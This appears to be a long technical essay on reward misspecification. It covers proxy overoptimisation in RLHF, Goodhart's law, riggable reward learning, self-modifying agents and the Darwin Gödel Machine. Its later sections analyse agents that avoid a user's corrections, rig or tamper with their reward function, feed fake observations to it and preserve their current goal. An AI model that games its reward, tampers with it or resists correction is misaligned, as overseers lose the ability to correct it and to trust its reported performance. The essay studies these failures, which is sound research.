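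This robot hasn't drifted when measured by the written reward. If a self-tuning agent had the same reward as its outer objective, training would push the agent towards the lava route too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer, Alice, wants, not as the definition of it. Alice chose it because it led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Another reward that leads to the same behaviour in those places is just as plausible an account of what she wants, even if it heavily penalises lava, which those places did not contain.

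To make this precise, they score a route ξ by a weighted sum of its features, wᵀφ(ξ). The features φ record things like the number of steps on grass, and w holds one weight for each feature. Write w̃ for the weights Alice wrote down, M̃ for the training environment, and φ̃ for the average features of the routes that a robot following w̃ would take there. The probability that some other set of weights w is what she really wants is

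P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

P(w) is the prior, meaning how plausible w was before Alice wrote anything. β represents how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. The numerator is large if the behaviour that Alice's reward produces in training would score well under w. Z(w) sums the same expression over all the rewards she could have written, so a w that gives every route a high score gains no advantage.

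No training route crosses lava, whatever reward Alice writes. The lava feature is 0 in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), so the fraction doesn't depend on the weight on lava. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot stays exactly as uncertain about the lava weight as it was at the start. Grass does appear in training, so the written reward narrows down the weight on grass.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

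This uncertainty has to affect the robot's plans, and maximising the average reward over all plausible weights would throw it away, because that gives the same plan as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and pick the route with the best worst case:

ξ* = arg max over ξ of [min over sampled w of wᵀφ(ξ)]

Suppose reaching the target adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.1. A short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a long route takes eight steps on dirt. The sample contains lava weights of −2, 0 and 2.

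| Weight on lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 (as written) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | −1.4 | 0.2 |

A robot that takes the reward literally chooses the short route, as does one that plans by the average. Only a robot that plans for the worst case goes around the unfamiliar cell. It would do the same if the cell held a pot of gold, a drawback that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the robot should eventually use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

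The worst case also depends on which feature values count as zero, because adding a constant to the features can change which weights look worst. In preliminary tests, the best zero point was the average features of the training routes, which makes the robot fall back on routes like those it would have taken in training. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route.

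The main tests measured the share of runs in which a robot entered lava on small grid maps. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while test maps also had 5 percent lava. Robots that used the inference and the cautious planner entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. The cautious robot headed for a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

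A harder version gave the robot 50 noisy measurements per cell and no lava feature. The method still helped when the designer fitted the reward to the raw measurements. All the robots did much worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could label lava as "target".

The method requires knowing where Alice tested her reward, and it assumes that the reward worked well there and that her errors are random. If she consistently misjudged grass, the robot would take the mistake for what she wanted. The true reward also has to be close to a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. To infer it, the robot has to solve many planning problems, which is manageable on a small grid. This method makes up for the designer's limits, whereas Singh and colleagues changed an agent's reward to make up for the agent's own.

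### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law can apply even when the environment does not change. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest is regressional. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones, because height is only partly related to skill. If the true value X and the proxy's error Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value at a proxy score p is

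E[X | proxy = p] = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, an option that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average, but average value still rises with the score.

This reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated among the top scores. The very highest scores then come mostly from huge errors.

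In the extremal form, optimisation goes beyond the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that. In the causal form, the proxy and the aim are correlated, but neither causes the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In the adversarial form, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

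An inaccurate proxy doesn't have to fail in any of these ways. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same constant. It still ranks every option correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. Harm comes from errors that favour particular behaviours.

### A large reward model in place of people

Language models made it possible to measure how far a proxy can be optimized before it stops tracking the designer's aim. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model serves as the proxy, and the language model is trained to produce answers that it scores highly. Measuring the true objective throughout training would require a large number of human judgements.

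In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3-family language models against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores without training on them.

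They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one to keep. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

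KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold score R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The second formula breaks down very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. In both, α sets how quickly optimisation pays off and β how quickly the damage grows. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

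The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, it gives these gold scores:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 60,000 answers gives a lower gold score here than choosing it from 10, although the highest proxy score rises every time the pool grows. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

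One sample question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

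Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size learned almost nothing. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only those two sizes, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

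### The same curve with newer models

Researchers have continued to see this rise and fall in the four years since these experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on rubrics, lists of criteria that another model checks. GPT-4o mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o mini gave climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46.

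The decline can start very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning correctly answered 50 percent of a small held-out set after 15 steps and 33 percent after 45, less than a tenth of the way through the run. Its proxy reward rose over the same steps. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model missed 141 that it had answered correctly before training, and correctly answered only 4 that it had missed. Its answers also grew longer and cited more sources.

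A proxy that is better at the start of training may not stay better. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they score do better on validation tests than those that score immediately, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a language model trains against them. Validation tests measure accuracy on existing answers, and training leads the language model to produce different kinds of answers.

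### When two rewards are safe to swap

A designer might want a simpler reward that never ranks two policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return from one and lowers the return from the other, and unhackable if no change does this.

For example, a cleaning robot's owner might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic, worth 1 to the owner, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot simply chooses a set of rooms to clean, because the one omitted room is never worth more to the owner than a room the proxy rewards.

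Even this proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans only the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.9 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions, where reward depends on the state and the action. The theorem applies if the available policies include at least one policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem still applies when the available policies are limited to those close to the best, or to those that are nearly deterministic, because these sets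 also contain a policy and all the small changes to it.

A finite list of policies allows more safe proxies. Any true reward then has a different, non-trivial proxy that is safe to use, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. These counts record how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition as a correction to an earlier one. With only two policies, the counts always lie on a line. If the two differ in true value, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these gives a useful new reward.

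The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never make that change. The theorem also covers cases that hardly matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues say that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across the solution to climate change, so a dishwashing reward that ignores the climate does little harm. They describe their definition as arguably too strict.

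*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent's policy before training. The proxy counts as hackable only if the best policy by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the best-of-n example, the gold score would fall below its starting level only beyond about 24 million samples. An agent can therefore lose much of the true reward it gained without the proxy counting as hackable.

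### Leaving out something the designer values

Many proxies are wrong because they leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a video recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

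Here is how such a system might develop, with starting values picked for illustration.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile because revenue and engagement start low and diversity is plentiful. After the midpoint, every further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, the loss stops when they reach zero.

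Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit under certain conditions. True utility and resource use must both rise continuously with every attribute, and the proxy must rise continuously with every attribute it includes. The agent must keep pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Finally, going too far in any direction must lead, loosely speaking, to a state that is either impossible or bad, which can result from diminishing returns on each attribute. The theorem then holds however the agent optimises and whichever attributes the designer included, as long as at least one is missing.

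### Stopping early and staying close

All these results suggest optimising less. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the proxy score goes on rising through the peak.

A common precaution is to penalise KL divergence from the original model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They note that this may depend on their training settings. Divergence is also a crude measure of risk, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot within a tight limit, and a large change in wording may affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

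How much divergence to allow depends on how good the proxy is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the limit to the number of comparisons, M, from which the proxy learned. They model rewards as independent normal variables and prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, allowing more divergence adds nothing to this limit, and it may lead to overoptimisation. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 doubles the useful divergence, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises the achievable gain by about 40 percent. So 500 times as much data buys a rather modest improvement.

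A test of the dependence on M used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted curve fitted the best gold scores closely, though a plain logarithm fitted them about as well for the smallest proxy.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a starker version of the argument for much more capable agents. It models an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy under a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe in the model, because causing a disaster takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The result relies on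 near-perfect optimisation, so it doesn't describe the agents in the experiments above.

### Changing the proxy as training goes on

Another reply is to replace the proxy before the agent has exploited it too far. People judge the agent's latest answers, a new reward model learns from those judgements, and training continues. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k such rounds:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

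With a single round, the gold score reaches a maximum of βd at some distance d. At that distance, k rounds would add βd log k to the score, so four rounds would multiply it by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter simulated judge and much smaller proxy reward models. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a little remained after four. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was reliable but limited what it could learn. Models that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from early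 overoptimisation.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, the designer should use each update to reward the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommender example, the designer should reward revenue and engagement until all four values reach 5, then stop. Utility is guaranteed to rise if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. If the agent might be wasteful, the designer's safest move in the worst case is to switch it off at once. An agent that could leave the attributes the proxy leaves out exactly as they were would also be safe, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The designer also has to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those missing from the proxy.

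Yang and colleagues vary the proxy without collecting new judgements by dropping a random 30 or 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns nothing on some steps. On science questions, the stronger judge scored models trained this way at about 53 percent at the end of training, compared with about 46 percent without the method. But ordinary training peaked at 67.5 percent, so stopping at the peak would have helped far more. Finding that peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much to run.

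*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies. The proposed fix lets the reward model adapt to the language model's internal states during training, which also gives the language model some influence over its own reward.

### Scores that steer and scores that report

A self-tuning agent may seem safer than a language model trained directly on a proxy, since the fixed score only judges changes to the inner objective. But judging those changes is also a form of optimisation. Suppose the outer score J′ is the true objective J* plus an error E. The direction in which the algorithm moves the learned settings η is then

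∂J′/∂η = ∂J*/∂η + ∂E/∂η

The algorithm optimizes only the sum of the true objective and the error, so it makes a change in η if that raises the error by more than it lowers the true objective. Held-out experience doesn't reveal an error that is the same in every stretch of data, such as the missing penalty for lava.

An agent that can adjust only γ has few ways to raise E. An agent that learns its reward or update rule has many more, so it would probably exploit a flawed outer score further. The studies of those systems did not measure this, however, and Gao and colleagues found similar peaks for language models of two sizes, which suggests that extra capacity does not always increase overoptimisation.

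Detecting such exploitation requires a measure that doesn't affect training. Gao and colleagues used the gold score this way, to plot curves. If a team instead stops training where the gold score peaks, the peak score will tend to overstate the model's quality. Suppose 30 saved versions of a model are equally good, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring version will seem about 2 points better than it is, on average. Yang and colleagues had 30 such measurements per run, and their largest improvement on the medical questions for the 8-billion-parameter model was 2.0 points. They avoided this particular bias by comparing averages over a fixed range of steps.

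Aouad and colleagues chose the number of samples n that gave the highest gold score, which is a sensible way to find out what a proxy could achieve. A designer who chose n this way for a product would need fresh questions, and preferably another judge, to measure the product's quality. Xu and colleagues put little pressure on the game score when they used it to choose γ′, but the pressure adds up if a team keeps revising its proxy until the final test looks good.

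New questions don't help if the new judge makes the same mistakes as the old one. A gold model and its proxies may do so, especially if they come from the same family, so Yang and colleagues took their two judges from different companies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Human judges can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

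## Agents that can influence the objective they learn or the test they face

The language models that Gao and colleagues trained could exploit a reward model's mistakes, but they could not change the reward model. An agent that learns its reward while it acts can sometimes do both. For example, when designers retrain the reward model on the agent's latest answers, those answers affect what will earn a reward later.

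*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Even if the designer fixes the learning rule completely, the agent may still influence which reward function it learns, because its actions produce the evidence the rule uses.

### A child who asks a parent

A child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent, and the parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. The banker reward is easier to earn and gives 10, while the doctor reward gives 1.

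Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, and either answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | unriggable but influenceable |
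| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents agree, the answer is the same whichever one the child asks, so the child can only discover it. If they answer independently, the child can't make "banker" more likely on average, but when they disagree, the career still depends on which parent the child asks. If the child knows beforehand how they disagree, it can choose its reward by choosing which parent to ask.

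### The definitions in symbols

The symbol h stands for a complete history of actions and observations, π for the agent's policy, and μ for an environment, which here means a pair of parents with their answers. The symbol ξ stands for the agent's prior beliefs about which environment it is in. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R after each history h.

The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule q that assigns reward functions to environments, before the agent does anything, such that

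P(R | h, ρ) = Σ q(R | μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum is over environments. The history then matters only as evidence about μ.

The process is unriggable if every policy leads to the same reward function on average. With e(h) for the average reward function after history h, the sum

Σ P(h | π, ξ) e(h)

over histories must not depend on π, and this must remain true from any point partway through a history.

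These definitions separate the first two families in the table. Suppose a rule q existed for parents who answer independently, and consider a family in which the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". When the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker reward, although the father might disagree, so q would have to assign the banker reward to this family. By the same argument, when the father says "doctor", q would have to assign the doctor reward to the same family, so no such rule can exist.

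The agent itself maximises

V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

In the last part, R scores the history h, but h also determines R. An agent can therefore raise V by doing well, or by arranging to learn a reward function that gives high scores.

### What the theorems prove

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history. The same behaviour is therefore best under both processes.

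The equivalent process may contain reward functions that nobody proposed, which makes this result less reassuring. For parents who answer independently, it assigns 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to a family where both say "banker", and an even mixture of the two rewards to a family where they disagree. The averages are still correct, since after the mother says "banker", the rewards for the two families still possible average to the plain banker reward. But the first reward counts medical success as a loss, which no designer intended to teach the child.

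Their other main theorem is about policies that sacrifice reward with certainty, meaning that another policy would certainly have done better by every reward function the agent might learn. Under an unriggable process, the best policy never does this. Under a riggable process it may, and the reward functions can always be replaced, without changing the structure of the learning, so that it does. For instance, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses 1 point under both rewards. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father, even though asking the mother scores lower than asking the father under either reward function.

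Unriggable processes also have a weakness, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded for a Black win when it plays White and for a White win when it plays Black. With or without the swap, the reward is equally likely to be for a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Unriggability constrains only the average reward function. The swap leaves that average unchanged but reverses which reward goes with which side, so the agent tries to lose when the designer wanted it to win.

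### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues modeled the career choice as a grid of 12 squares. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is an equal mix of the banker and doctor rewards.

They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, which uses the reward it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. That policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defines the true reward whether or not the agent asks her. Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and the researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the value of the best policy.

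| Belief about the parents | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother, hears an answer it could already predict, and walks back to the money, which takes five steps instead of one. It makes the trip because the learning rule gives the full banker reward only if the mother's answer is in the history.

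In the second row, the agent never asks either parent, because both would say "doctor" and it could then earn at most 1. By staying uncertain, it can count half of the money, for an expected reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Since the true reward is the doctor's, the money is worth nothing and the agent loses 0.1.

With independent answers, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents agree, it still scores 5.2. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, so the average is 2.45. This loss depends on the stipulation that the mother is right. If the default policy had gone to the father, the same behaviour would have scored 5.2. The loss from avoiding the question doesn't depend on which parent is stipulated to be right, because in that case both give the same answer.

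### The counterfactual repair and its price

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain the repair. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but the note doesn't change its goal.

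In symbols, choose a default policy π₀ and define

q(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

This turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The real agent's actions don't appear in the formula.

The drawback is that designers must settle a great deal in advance. They must choose π₀, which the gridworld shows can determine which reward is correct. They must define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to work out what would have happened. They also lose the ability to change their minds freely, since Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. The fixed discount γ′ in the Atari agents is a very simple case of the same trade-off, since neither the agent's actions nor anything the designers discovered during training could change it.

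### When an agent has reason to rewrite its own goal

The child influences its reward through evidence, but an agent with access to its own code might rewrite the reward directly. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when that would be the agent's best choice. They imagine a very capable chess-playing agent that works through a text interface with a bug. One command replaces the agent's utility function, which it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

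Whether the command is worth using depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts its later actions from | Attitude to the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have then | its present policy (the result is the same with the changed one) | uses it |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it will have after the change | avoids it |

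The command guarantees the hedonistic agent a total of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum for any history, so winning at chess no longer matters to it. The ignorant agent gains nothing from the command but foresees no harm either, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, which is a loss according to its present function.

Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its actions under any policy it later switches to will be just as good by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The proof assumes that the agent can predict the effects of changing itself and that such changes don't affect what it observes. It doesn't rule out another kind of cheating, in which the agent alters the chess program to report wins that never happened.

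*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier: an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function, and will not change its discount either. The earlier choice between a reward of 1 now (A) and a reward of 2 after five steps (B) shows why the discount stays fixed. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes B, which it values at 1.18. If it lowered γ to 0.8, it would take A, worth only 1, so it keeps γ at 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.8 takes A. If it raised γ to 0.9, it would take B, which is worth only 0.66 at its present discount, so it keeps γ at 0.8.

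A designer who wants the larger total would welcome this in the first agent and be frustrated by it in the second. An agent that judges the future by its present function has reason to preserve its objective, whether that objective is good or bad. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent meant to learn its goal over time has reason to turn itself into one that stops learning, and that an agent whose exploration lowers its expected score has reason to stop exploring.

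### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs that keep the protection without the resistance to correction. They diagram which variables can affect which, and search for a path from an action, through the reward function, to a later reward. Tampering can help the agent only if such a path exists.

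Their test case is a grid in which the designer wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area. The agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. If it passes a square where a user stands, the user corrects the function. Other squares flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

| What the agent maximises | What its best policy does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will observe at each step | sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
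| Its present function, foreseeing that later actions will follow any changed function | avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| Its present function, planning as if that function will govern all later actions | leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds |
| The intended function, which it infers from what the user says | goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

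The agents in the two middle rows both judge the future by their present reward function. One of them is correctable because its planning ignores how a change to that function would affect its later behaviour. The same omission left the ignorant agent of 2016 at risk of damaging itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore base the choice between the two agents on whether guarding the reward function against accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

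The agent that infers the intended function avoids both faults if it interprets the user correctly. If the designer gives it a wrong model of how the user's statements relate to what the user wants, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It may also have reason to get information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

All these arguments depend on the reward function being private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, for example, an agent may gain by changing it to show them that it will cooperate.

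Even if the agent never changes the reward function, it can change the function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and the unchanged reward function then rewards it for them. One proposed remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, which it has to keep accurate to plan. This works only if the reward function can interpret that estimate correctly.

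### Do meta-gradient agents face this incentive?

In the agents of Xu and colleagues, γ changes throughout training, and the experience an agent collects determines whether it rises or falls. The definitions of Armstrong and colleagues apply here too, because their reward functions score whole histories, as a discounted return does. The process is riggable because different policies lead to different values of γ on average. For example, a two-choice agent that has almost stopped trying B keeps its short-sighted objective because it collects too little evidence against it, much as the gridworld agent kept half a banker's reward by never asking.

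The two behaviours are similar but have different causes. The gridworld agent learned not to ask because not asking raised its return. In the Atari agents, the inner update credits an action with the return that followed it, computed at a single value of η. The update doesn't include the action's later effect on η, so an action that moved γ towards a value that produces higher returns would get no credit for doing so. These agents are therefore most like the agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds that plans as if its current function will last.

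Similarly, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, may naturally ignore future changes to its reward function. The 2016 paper does not count Q-learning as self-modification, because a single fixed procedure turns each history into an action, even though the agent's habits change. An algorithm that adjusts γ by a rule the designer wrote is also a fixed procedure of this kind.

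Using a standard algorithm does not guarantee that an agent will lack an incentive to influence its objective, since the agents that learned to avoid their parents also used Q-learning. Their state included the current belief about the reward, and their returns counted rewards under later beliefs, so changing the belief changed the return. The network of Xu and colleagues also receives the current η as an input, but its returns don't include rewards calculated under later values of η. A designer would create that link by training a policy on rewards summed over a long period in which the reward function was changing. A critic might even learn a weak form of the link by accident, if some states regularly came just before the learned reward function began giving higher rewards. The conclusion that meta-gradient agents lack the incentive therefore rests on how their updates are computed, and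 Xu and colleagues did not test it by experiment.

An agent's test can also become corrupted without any policy planning it. If a search tries many variations and keeps those with the best scores, it may keep one that happens to disable the measurement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Practical systems can't produce such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks.

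Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement, and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
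4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The agent can change its own code, including the tools and working methods it uses to make further changes. The language model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for running the archive stay fixed. Over 80 rounds, the agents acquired finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

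| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairs to real software), tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several languages), tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
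| SWE-bench, with a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The drop from 38.0 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot is expected when a search picks its winner by the score on a small set of tasks. The rest of the gain appears to be real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's score on a benchmark its search had never used, and its advantage grew with a model it had not been designed around. So in the main experiment, the agents wrote thousands of lines of their own code under the guidance of a fixed test without drifting much, judged by coding ability. The benchmarks don't measure other things a designer might care about, such as whether the code is secure. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify flaws that a benchmark doesn't measure, though they found no harmful behaviour in their agents.

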